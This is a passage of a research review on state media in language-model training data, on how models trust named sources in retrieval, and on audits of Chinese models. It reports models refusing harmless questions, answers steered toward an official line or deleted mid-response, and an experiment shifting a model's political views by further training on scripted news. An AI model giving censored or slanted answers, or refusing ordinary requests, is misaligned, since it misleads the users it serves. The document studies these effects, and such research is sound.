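The controlled outlets' share of pages rose in two steps. In late 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. The controlled share then jumped from 70% in late 2023 to 81% in early 2024, and reached 91% by March 2025. This time, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues conclude that independent publishers had begun to block web crawlers. A website can do this with a short file listing unwanted crawlers, and Common Crawl respects such requests.

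The explanation is plausible because publishers that want to be paid have a reason to block crawlers, while governments that want readers have a reason to allow them. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, whereas publishers such as *The New York Times* are suing to keep AI companies from using their articles without payment. But Li and colleagues inferred the explanation from the page counts and did not inspect the publishers' settings. Developers who buy articles from publishers or run their own crawlers may also have a different mix from the one in FineWeb.

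The 2025 reclassification of the U.S. Agency for Global Media also affects the trend. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so even the agency's Voice of America articles from 2013 count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, but from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%.

The change matters more for individual countries. The United States has the most English state media pages, 15.7 million. All of them would have counted as independent under the earlier ratings, but 58.3% now count as controlled. That is about 9.2 million pages, more than the 8.3 million from Russia. Singapore, South Africa and Qatar, the home of Al Jazeera, also supply more controlled pages in English than China, which has 2.35 million. The 93% is therefore a poor measure of how much Russian or Chinese government text an English model is trained on.

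We can't tell from the small overall share how much influence these outlets have, because it is a share of all web pages, including shops, forums and recipes. Li and colleagues did not calculate the outlets' share of news. For a question about a little-reported border dispute, the relevant figure would be their share of the few pages that discuss it.

### How Russian and Ukrainian outlets describe Crimea

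Crimea is one subject that one side dominates in this way. WorldStateMedia has about fifty English pages from Russian state outlets for every one from a Ukrainian state outlet. Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements from 269,001 of the two countries' articles and group the statements by topic. In English, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most Crimean topics. The two countries' shares were much closer in a comparison of Russian-language articles from Russia with Ukrainian-language articles from Ukraine.

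The outlets differ on much more than whether Crimea "rejoined" Russia or Russia annexed it:

| Subject | Russian state outlets | Ukrainian state outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum of March 2014 | 96.77% of voters in Crimea chose to join Russia | The vote took place under pressure from the Russian military |
| Naval clash in the Kerch Strait, November 2018 | Three Ukrainian vessels crossed the Russian border illegally | Russian ships fired on three Ukrainian vessels and seized them |
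| The Mejlis, a Crimean Tatar representative body | An extremist organisation | The Tatars' legitimate representatives, whom Russia persecutes |

Some of these statements do not contradict each other. An article can accurately report the official result of the referendum without mentioning the soldiers. A model trained mostly on such articles could learn a one-sided account even if every sentence in them is accurate.

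To find what best separated the two sides, the researchers gave a program 19 yes-or-no questions to apply to each English article on Crimea. At each step, the program selected the question expected to reveal the most about the article's country of origin. For 93.9% of articles, it used the question of whether the text described Crimea as part of Russia. The study covers only state outlets, but private newspapers and foreign broadcasters have also written a great deal about Crimea in English, so the fifty-to-one ratio does not describe all of a model's training data on the subject.

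### What commercial models have memorised

An open collection shows only what a developer could have used, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces in commercial models by testing whether they could complete official phrases. A model can reproduce only a small part of its training text, usually passages that appeared many times. The researchers therefore picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated text, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one.

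The researchers measured the difference between the model's ending and the real one by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. If both endings have twenty characters and turning one into the other takes seven changes, the distance is 0.35. The researchers counted any distance below 0.4 as memorised, which is fairly lenient. For example, one official phrase describes countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model's version described countries that want to develop while keeping their unique culture, and its distance of 0.37 counted as memorised. In other cases the model recited a string of party slogans without error.

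The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. Each model completed these at least as often as the phrases from ordinary pages. Waight and colleagues also repeat the test with newer models on a companion website.

Guessing is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the official phrases were harder to guess than ordinary text. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, 44% of the openings from ordinary pages had only one continuation, compared with 6.5% of the official openings. The ordinary openings with only one continuation often came from standard copyright notices.

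The rates do not show how much state-coordinated text the models trained on, because the researchers chose the phrases that models were most likely to have memorized. Official language also appears on so many ordinary sites that a model that reproduces a slogan may have learned it from a manufacturer's website. To address this, the researchers also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from scripts that many newspapers had printed. Models could reproduce some of those too, which is better evidence that they had trained on whole articles.

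### Training a model on scripted news

Memorising a slogan need not change a model's opinions. To test whether official text does so, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They chose it partly because it had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies of the model trained on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the state had scripted;
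- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, with similar topics, dates and lengths;
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, of similar length, without state-coordinated text.

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, saving a version after every 6,400. They then trained every version, and an unaltered copy of Llama 2, on the same mostly English instructions so that they could answer questions. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the unaltered model's and judged which was more favourable to China.

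If training had made no difference, each version would have won about half of these comparisons. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80%. This figure measures how often its answer was the more favourable of the two, not how much more favourable it was. The other two kinds of text also moved the model in China's favour, but less. Part of the shift therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and part from something particular to scripted news. The match between scripted and unscripted articles was only approximate, because the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance".

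The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese after the full 64,000 examples, show how far they could move:

| Further training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state news | No, the political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted state news | No, China is a democracy that fully reflects the people's will |

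The order was less neat when the models were asked whether local elections in China are fair. The unaltered model answered that they were "to a certain extent", and the model trained on scripted news praised the government's commitment to fair elections. The model trained on unscripted news called the elections fair but mentioned that candidates need government approval. The model trained on ordinary web pages also called them fair and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system.

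Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less, and answers in English changed a little. Answers about China changed much more than answers about other countries. The results also held for Llama 3.1 8B, a later and smaller model.

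Most of the differences between the experiment and commercial training probably make the effect look larger. Scripted news was the last text used to train the model before its instruction training, and models tend to retain late material better. It was also the only new text added to this copy of the model, whereas in CulturaX official wording appears in fewer than one Chinese document in sixty. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the existing ones. Commercial developers also do far more post-training. When Waight and colleagues translated the instructions into Chinese, the effect of scripted news weakened, so post-training in the same language may partly counteract it.

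One difference works in the other direction, because the researchers added official text without removing any criticism of the government. The experiment therefore leaves out the effect of censorship. It shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, and that it changes them more than similar unscripted news does. How much scripted news changes a commercial model's answers remains unknown, so the team then compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English.

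### What filtering could remove

Developers already filter spam and pornography out of training text, and could do the same with state media. The Latvian company Tilde has tried this with Russian state media. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's open-weight model, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained for 34 European languages. Before training, Tilde removed sites on public and custom blacklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes pro-Russian articles in many languages. The paper treats excluding the sanctioned outlets as a legal obligation, although the EU's ban does not mention training data.

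They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They argued that Russian pages on these subjects tend to give one view, however many people write them, because Russian law punishes dissent on the war and on LGBT rights.

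Unlike a list of domains, a topic filter finds a page wherever it appears, but it does not distinguish between positions on the topic. A Russian exile's article against the war uses much of the same vocabulary as a government article in favour of it, so the filter could delete both. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. They applied the topic filter only to Russian, so propaganda in the other 33 languages could still get through from sites not on a blacklist. They also did not test the finished model for political bias or train a second one without the filter, so nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers.

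Matching text against known scripts, as Waight and colleagues did, would be more selective. It would remove a script on a manufacturer's website and keep an exile's essay that did not quote one. However, it requires a large collection of known scripts, which few countries other than China are likely to have, and it would miss paraphrases and translations. It would also remove some independent reports that quote official statements at length, unless the developer deleted only the matching passages.

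Any of these filters would do more harm to a model trained in a small language. Removing every state outlet would take away 0.2% of a Chinese model's web pages but almost 18% of a Uyghur model's, leaving the Uyghur model few pages from which to learn the language. Filtering also has to happen before training, because it is difficult to remove the influence of particular texts afterwards without making the model worse in other ways.

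Even a perfect filter could not recover articles that censorship kept off the web. If a developer removed all scripted accounts of a party congress from its Chinese data, the remaining pages would still come largely from people who could not publish criticism of the congress. To train on other views, the developer would have to add Chinese text from places such as Taiwan or from writers abroad.

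## Which sources models believe when given documents

Official text in the training data can change a model's answers, but a model learns from so many texts that nobody can trace a given answer to one of them. Experiments measure source trust most directly when they give the model a document and change only its text or its stated author, though most of these experiments use invented or Western sources.

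### The same statement from a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether an author's nationality affects how far a model agrees with a text. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the sovereignty of Taiwan, 4,800 in total. Every model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

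When the statements had no source, the models mostly agreed with one another, with average ratings above 90%. When the same statements came from "a person from China", all four models agreed less. The effect was strongest in the Chinese model, whose average rating fell by 6.18 points across all topics. On international politics the falls were larger:

| Model | Developer's country | Fall in agreement, in points |
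|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | China | 24.4 |
| Grok 2 | United States | 14.2 |
| Mistral | France | 4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | United States | 2.6 |

The models' explanations suggest that they lowered ratings when a statement didn't fit what they expected someone from the author's country to say, rather than because they distrusted Chinese authors in general. DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should uphold the One-China principle. Its rating of a pro-Ukrainian statement dropped from 95% to 15% because the statement departed from China's official neutrality. Similarly, Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal public healthcare, but 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", because the statement did not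 match the American system.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models associate people with their government's position and rate a statement lower when it doesn't fit. If so, the rating reflects how well the statement fits its author more than how reliable the author is. The results by topic are consistent with this. Attribution to a Chinese person made no visible difference for statements about the environment. On the war in Gaza, it raised DeepSeek's agreement by 1.17 points, while attribution to an American lowered it by 1.47.

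A better test would include statements that defend Beijing's position, which a model would mark down if it distrusted Chinese authors but not if it were checking for fit. The 4,800 statements do not separate the two explanations well, because the models generated them and all four could accept most of them.

DeepSeek's response to its own name is stronger evidence of an official line. When the researchers presented one of Grok 2's statements on Taiwan as DeepSeek's own, DeepSeek's rating of it dropped from 50% to 0%, and its explanation cited the One-China policy. In its written reasoning, the model weighed the quality of the argument against the Chinese government's position. This is a single example, but DeepSeek also differed from the other models on Taiwan when no source was given, agreeing with Grok 2's statements only 56% on average, compared with 92% for its own. Germani and Spitale's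 argument that talk of national ideologies in AI is premature fits most of the topics they tested, but not Taiwan.

### Choosing between named outlets

Khan and colleagues tested models' preferences between news outlets rather than nationalities, which is closer to the choices a news assistant makes. They gave twelve models equivalent articles labelled with the names of different outlets, from a set of 60 American, European and Chinese ones. If a model ignored the names, every outlet would win half of its comparisons, and the standard deviation of the win rates would be zero. It was 14.3 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and 19.2 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same web text.

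The researchers then tested models on real news from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than centrist or left-leaning ones, and showing the outlets' names widened the gap. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices largely followed the names, so a model could choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a centrist or left-leaning outlet. An apparent political preference can therefore be partly a preference for certain outlets. Telling the models to set aside preconceptions about news sources had little effect and sometimes strengthened the lean.

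How often an outlet appears in training text does not alone explain these preferences. Khan and colleagues searched ten public training collections for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. The number of Xinhua articles in a training collection may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model treats the name Xinhua. A model can learn Xinhua's account of an event from its articles, but learn from other people's writing about Xinhua to rank it low as a source.

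A model's preference for a source can also outweigh the quality of what the source offers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models that searched for products, hotels and research papers on a user's behalf. When an item from a preferred source met one fewer of the user's requirements than an item from a source the model disliked, the model still chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. When the preferred source had the better item, the model almost never chose the worse one. Hiding the sources or supplying information missing from the listings weakened the preference, which suggests that models partly use a source's name to fill gaps in what they know. The study did not cover news, but a model reading a report from a war zone has many such gaps.

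### Governments, newspapers and repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables attributed to invented sources, which avo 

id the reputations that are hard to separate from a real outlet's type. The models generally preferred government offices to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Most models rarely chose to say that the question could not be answered, even though nothing in the tables settled it.

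The disputed facts in the experiment were matters such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, and a civil registry is a good source for a date of birth. The results don't show that models would believe every government claim, such as a defence ministry's count of its own casualties. The experiment was also entirely in English, with newspaper names modelled on American ones. Schuster and colleagues expect that the ranking might differ in other languages.

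The preference for government offices was easy to overturn by repeating the rival claim. The researchers set one government table against social media users who gave a different answer, and varied how the users' answer appeared:

| What the model read against the government's table | Average change in preference, in points | Which answer the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, under two users' names | 33.9 | The users' |
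| The same table twice, under one user's name | 30.0 | The user's |
| One table, under two users' names | 6.2 | The government's |

A second copy of the text had far more effect than a second person vouching for it. This weakness is particularly relevant to state-coordinated media, because if fifty newspapers print the same script, a search may return several copies and the model may treat the repetition as evidence. Nobody has tested this with real scripts, but it could happen even if the model regards none of the newspapers as reliable.

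Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Google's small Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider the sources' credibility. In one comparison, this combination cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government's table over one without a source. Deleting duplicate documents would be simpler, but real articles often repeat a claim in different words, and several independent reports of the same fact are stronger evidence than one.

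### News brands in images

Models increasingly read web pages as screenshots, where a logo can identify the publisher. *Brand-as-Memory* tested this with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Its main experiment showed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of six articles on dull, non-political subjects, each under the names of eight outlets, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. Credibility was the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

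| Outlet | Credibility (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | +6.32 |
| Reuters | +5.80 |
| *The Guardian* | +4.42 |
| BBC | +3.91 |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.48 |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.06 |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 |

A score of +6.32 means that "yes" was more than 500 times as probable as "no". At −4.59, "no" was about 100 times as probable as "yes". The top four outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Layout cannot explain the gap of six between the *Daily Mail* and the *National Enquirer*, which shared the same one. Logos without the outlets' names also produced large differences.

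The model's ranking was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates news outlets. The rank correlation was 0.88, but with only eight outlets, its plausible range runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The rankings also clearly disagreed in places. For example, the model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the website rates it lower.

To compare the influence of the outlet's name with that of the content, the study used well-sourced articles and versions of the same articles with warning signs of poor reporting. Changing the outlet affected the model's judgement about 1.8 times as much as changing the content. Because the question was about the source, a sensible reader would also have given the name considerable weight. A more telling experiment adjusted the activity in the layers where the judgement formed, about two-thirds of the way through the network. This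 reduced the name's dominance over the content by 41%, which shows that the model was using a stored impression of the outlet.

All eight outlets are British or American, and only the BBC counts as state media. The result shows that a model from a Chinese developer can rank Western newspapers much as a Western rating service does, but not where the model would rank Xinhua, RT or Al Jazeera.

### Asking models to rate outlets

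The simplest way to find out which sources models trust would be to ask them to rate outlets. According to the summary in *Brand-as-Memory*, an audit by Yang and Menczer found that models' credibility ratings agreed only moderately with those of human experts, and that whether a model rated an outlet at all depended on the outlet's popularity. Many small state broadcasters might therefore receive no rating. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of 2,302 outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess news sites.

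Ratings may also exaggerate the preferences that guide a model's behaviour. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini directly which of two outlets had higher standards, the standard deviation of the win rates was 28.8 points, twice as large as when the model chose between articles. Schuster and colleagues also found that direct questions mostly produced stronger preferences than the conflicting tables.

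No study has properly compared how models from different countries rank state outlets. Khan and colleagues had most of what this requires, since their list included Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and the *Global Times*, and their models came from American, French and Chinese developers. But they did not analyse how a developer's country affected the way its models treated these outlets, and the models also differed in size and training.

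The closest the researchers came to a matched pair of models was two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with Meta's post-training and one with DeepSeek's. Across the 60 outlets, the standard deviation was 14.6 points for Meta's version and 0.6 for DeepSeek's. The names hardly mattered to the results for DeepSeek's version, so its training did not make it favour Chinese outlets in this test. It may not have been judging articles on their merits, however. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first article would also appear indifferent to the names.

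*Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) compares how Chinese and Western models rate articles instead of outlets. The Chinese models tended to emphasise how new and descriptive the information was, while the Western ones gave higher scores for subjectivity, fluency and presentation. Chinese models also gave articles about the United States lower scores for structure than Western models gave articles about China. The comparison does not show whether these differences come from the subject, the writing style or the source. A proper test would attribute the same articles, in several languages, to Xinhua, RT, Voice of America and the BBC, and give them to models of similar size from each country.

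### Retrieval from one government's media

Experiments with labels don't test the most obvious way a state outlet can influence an answer, which is through the content of its articles. Li and colleagues tested this with WorldStateMedia, their collection of state media articles. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in English and the languages of the countries that claim them. For each question, the model had to choose which country a territory belongs to. The four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, all date from 2024, and none came from a Chinese developer.

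The researchers varied which articles the models read before answering. One setup searched only the state media of the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian retrieved articles from Russian outlets. The other searched the pooled state media of every country that claimed the territory. They ran each setup once with English articles, which are mainly for foreign readers, and once with articles in other languages, which are mainly for domestic readers. They also tested the models without retrieval and with Wikipedia articles.

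Three scores describe the answers. Agreement with Wikipedia is 100 if the answer in English matches the one recorded from Wikipedia, and 0 if it does not. Consistency is the percentage of pairs of answers, across languages, that name the same country. Geopolitical bias compares the language of the country in control with the languages of the other claimants:

bias = (C − N) / N,

where C is the agreement with Wikipedia of answers in the controlling country's language, and N is the average agreement of answers in the other claimants' languages.

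Crimea can serve as an example. Suppose a model answers "Russia" in Russian, and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian and English. Russia controls the peninsula, so C comes from the Russian answer and N from the Ukrainian one. The scores depend on which country the answer key names:

| Score | If the key names Ukraine | If the key names Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Wikipedia | 100 | 0 |
| Consistency | 1 of 3 pairs = 33.3 | 1 of 3 pairs = 33.3 |
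| Geopolitical bias | (0 − 100) / 100 = −100% | (100 − 0) / 0, undefined |

Consistency does not depend on the key, so it is still meaningful to someone who rejects Wikipedia's view of a dispute. The bias score makes little sense for a single territory with two claimants, because N can only be 0 or 100, but it is useful when calculated from averages over many territories. For example, if answers matched the key 80% of the time in the controlling countries' languages and 38% of the time in the other claimants' languages, the bias would be (80 − 38) / 38, or about 111%.

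### Why pooling made answers consistent but not more accurate

For every model, and for both English and domestic articles, pooling the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the bias score, probably because the model had more similar evidence in each language. When each question retrieves only one country's articles, the model reads Russia's case before answering in Russian and Ukraine's case before answering in Ukrainian. With a pooled collection, questions in either language can retrieve articles from both sides.

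But the shared answer may not match Wikipedia's. Suppose that after pooling, the model in the Crimea example answers "Russia" in all three languages. Consistency rises from 33.3 to 100. If the answer in the key is Ukraine, agreement with Wikipedia falls from 100 to 0, because the English answer has changed. This example is extreme, but Li and colleagues also found that agreement fell most with the pooled collections. They suggest that the competing opinions and justifications led the models to change the answers they would otherwise have given.

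Unequal numbers of articles could add to the problem. A search for the closest matches will often return more articles from the country that has published more, and Russian articles far outnumber Ukrainian ones in the English collection. This imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement fell most with articles in domestic languages, where coverage of Crimea, at least, is much more even.

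Retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and article collection, made little difference in 6 and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight combinations. This contrast overstates the harm done by state media because the answer key came from Wikipedia, which gave models an advantage when they retrieved its articles.

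### Why English-language state media divided answers most

The bias score was highest when the model read only one country's English articles. It exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, meaning answers in the controlling countries' languages matched Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages. The same countries' articles in their own languages had a smaller effect. This may be surprising, since governments often have more control over what their own citizens read.

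Li and colleagues offer two explanations. English articles for foreign readers may argue the government's case more forcefully, while domestic outlets can assume their readers agree and report on water supplies or local officials. Models may also be more easily persuaded by English text, which makes up much of their training data. The experiment changed the language and the intended audience together, so it cannot separate their effects. Repeating the test with domestic articles translated into English would help, since a large effect would point to the language.

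If the articles are causing the problem, a developer could limit how many come from any one government's foreign service. If the models are instead too easily swayed by English, English articles from any source would have the same effect, and the developer would have to change the training.

### Mixing sources as a remedy

Mixing sources is an attractive remedy because no one has to decide which government is right. The pooled results support using it when a service's answers change with the language of the question, but not as a way to make answers more accurate, at least when the mixture contains only the claimants' own state media.

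The experiments on repetition suggest that if a search returns six articles repeating one country's claim and one giving the other's, the model may follow the repeated claim. To build a better mixture, a service could merge the six into one entry that names all their publishers. This entry would resemble the single table under two users' names, which had little effect on the models in Schuster and colleagues' test. The service could also limit the number of articles from each country. Neither step has been tested on territorial disputes.

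The choice of outlets may matter as much as their balance. Li and colleagues pooled only state media from countries that claim the territory, so every article came from an interested party. They did not test a mixture that included private newspapers, independent broadcasters from other countries or court rulings. Adding those sources would show whether mixing itself lowers accuracy, or whether accuracy fell because the models were given only the claimants' arguments.

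## Audits of models built in different countries

Few of the experiments with supplied documents compared models from different countries. Audits make this comparison by asking models from different countries the same questions, usually without supplying documents, and scoring the answers. Auditors mainly look at whether the model refused, whether its answer was accurate, and whose framing it adopted. These can vary independently. For example, a model that gets every fact about the 1989 Tiananmen protests right and then calls the army's response necessary has neither refused nor made a factual error, but it has adopted the Chinese government's framing.

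An audit measures source trust only indirectly, since it can't show whether a model learned an official account from state media or from its developer's sample answers. Models from different countries also differ in size and age, so the better audits include comparison questions or change one condition at a time.

### Refusals in Chinese models from 2023 to early 2025

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They tested seven of the nine in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025, so their figures apply to the first Chinese chatbots rather than current ones.

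The researchers wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that the authorities had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. They held 100 separate conversations with nearly every model and asked all 145 questions in each, in random order, which gave 14,500 answers per language. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human readers more than 90% of the time.

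| Model | Refused when asked in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 8% |
| Llama 2 (two versions), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o (United States) | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10%, GPT models only |

The difference in refusals is large and consistent, but the difference in accuracy is less so, because two of the Chinese models fall within the American range. BaiChuan's low figure of 8% for complete inaccuracy is also misleading, because it can't include refusals, which made up 60% of BaiChuan's responses. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about one in five of the answers it gave was completely inaccurate.

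Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into three kinds. In a refutation, the model disputes the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. One model described internet censorship as lawful management that creates a "clean space" but did not mention the national firewall. In a fabrication, the model invents information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

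The refutation is the most interesting of these for source trust, because the model treats a well-documented fact's absence from official sources as evidence against it. The fabrication could be a guess by a model trained on little text about Liu, rather than a result of censorship, although censorship could also explain why there was so little text.

Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. Some of the refused questions were harmless. For example, DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

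### How far regulation explains the gap

Pan and Xu think Chinese companies restrict their models to comply with the law. They consider three other explanations: that Chinese training text is different, that Chinese customers want different things, and that Chinese developers had fewer resources.

To test the first explanation, that Chinese text was responsible, they also asked the questions in English. If it were correct, models should refuse much less in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was smaller than that between Chinese and American models. To test the other two, they looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu. A model that refused because it was badly made should refuse these too. The Chinese models refused them much less often than the full set, and the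 gap with American models narrowed.

The second test is good evidence against poor engineering as an explanation, but weaker evidence against the influence of training text. Censorship removes text on sensitive subjects, so a model trained on censored text would also do worst on those subjects. The English questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because what a model learns from text in one language can affect its answers in another.

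The timing of model releases also provides some evidence that regulation increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models that came out afterwards. The American models changed little over the same period. But this is a single model, and ChatGLM began as an academic project, which could also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu say their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

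They also questioned the models through programming interfaces, whose answers might differ from what app users see. In their manual tests, services sometimes closed and deleted a whole conversation. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) gives a recent example. In November 2026, the group asked DeepSeek's app in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The app's visible reasoning showed that it had found 29 search results and opened five pages, including a *South China Morning Post* report and two Chinese reports on closed accounts. It began to summarise them, and then the text vanished. DeepSeek had retrieved relevant sources and was using them, so an auditor who recorded only the final screen would have misjudged which sources the model was willing to use.

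### From refusals to steered answers

More recent audits find fewer outright refusals and more steered answers. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, asked DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen over 100 questions on about 30 topics. It set the accounts' location to New York and their language to simplified Chinese. DeepSeek refused the most, while Ernie and Qwen tended to give longer answers that followed the official line. Setting the location to New York did not stop any of the three from following that line.

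A benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha covered 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. These percentages group very different behaviours together, and "balanced" is a demanding standard for questions that have a plain factual answer.

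In October 2026, Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models, put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports that an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' answers) classed 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7%) as censored, compared with 4 of 113 for Interpretic's own modified version of Qwen. The 86.7% does not show that censorship has grown since Pan and Xu's study, because they measured refusals, while Interpretic's test could also count a fluent answer as censored. Interpretic did not name the judge or report any human checks, and it tested political questions only in Chinese. It also had a conflict of interest, since a worse result for the original model makes its modified version look better.

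That conflict of interest is common in this field. For example, LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) is a press release for the company's tool for measuring such bias. Some of these companies may well be right, but researchers with no commercial interest need to replicate their results.

In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported research on Qwen, which Airbnb and Uber use and which CBS says has been downloaded more than three billion times. The researchers found that Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and CBS describes the model as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The developer could have kept the Tiananmen Square crackdown out of the training text or trained the model not to mention it, and the results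 would look the same to an outside tester.

Steering also affects questions that few people outside China would consider sensitive. For China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers asked Qwen about China's international reputation and made it begin its reasoning with a sentence about recalling what its fine-tuning required it to say about China. Qwen then wrote a list of instructions, and its answer listed achievements and no criticisms. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* quotes some of the instructions, including one to be "positive and constructive" about China. For other countries, Qwen wrote that it should stay neutral and objective.

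The model produced the same list each time, which suggests that the list reflects something in the model. But the opening sentence assumed that such instructions existed, and models often continue from a false premise. The one-sided answer has the same weakness, because the model wrote it after the list. A fairer test would leave out that opening, ask about the reputations of several countries, and compare the answers.

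The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* describes a NewsGuard audit that tested five Chinese models on ten false claims. When asked about China's alleged seizure of Sandy Cay, a reef in the South China Sea, all five gave the Chinese position and left out the Philippine one. NewsGuard also tested ten Western models for comparison, but on only two of the claims. They contradicted those claims almost every time.

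The change from refusing to steering has at least two plausible causes. China's standard for generative AI penalises frequent refusals as well as unwelcome answers. Companies that compete for foreign customers also have a commercial reason to avoid refusals, which users notice and dislike. The audits can't separate the effects of these two causes. The change makes the official line harder for users to detect, because a refusal at least shows them that something is missing.

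### The Vals AI audit of October 2026

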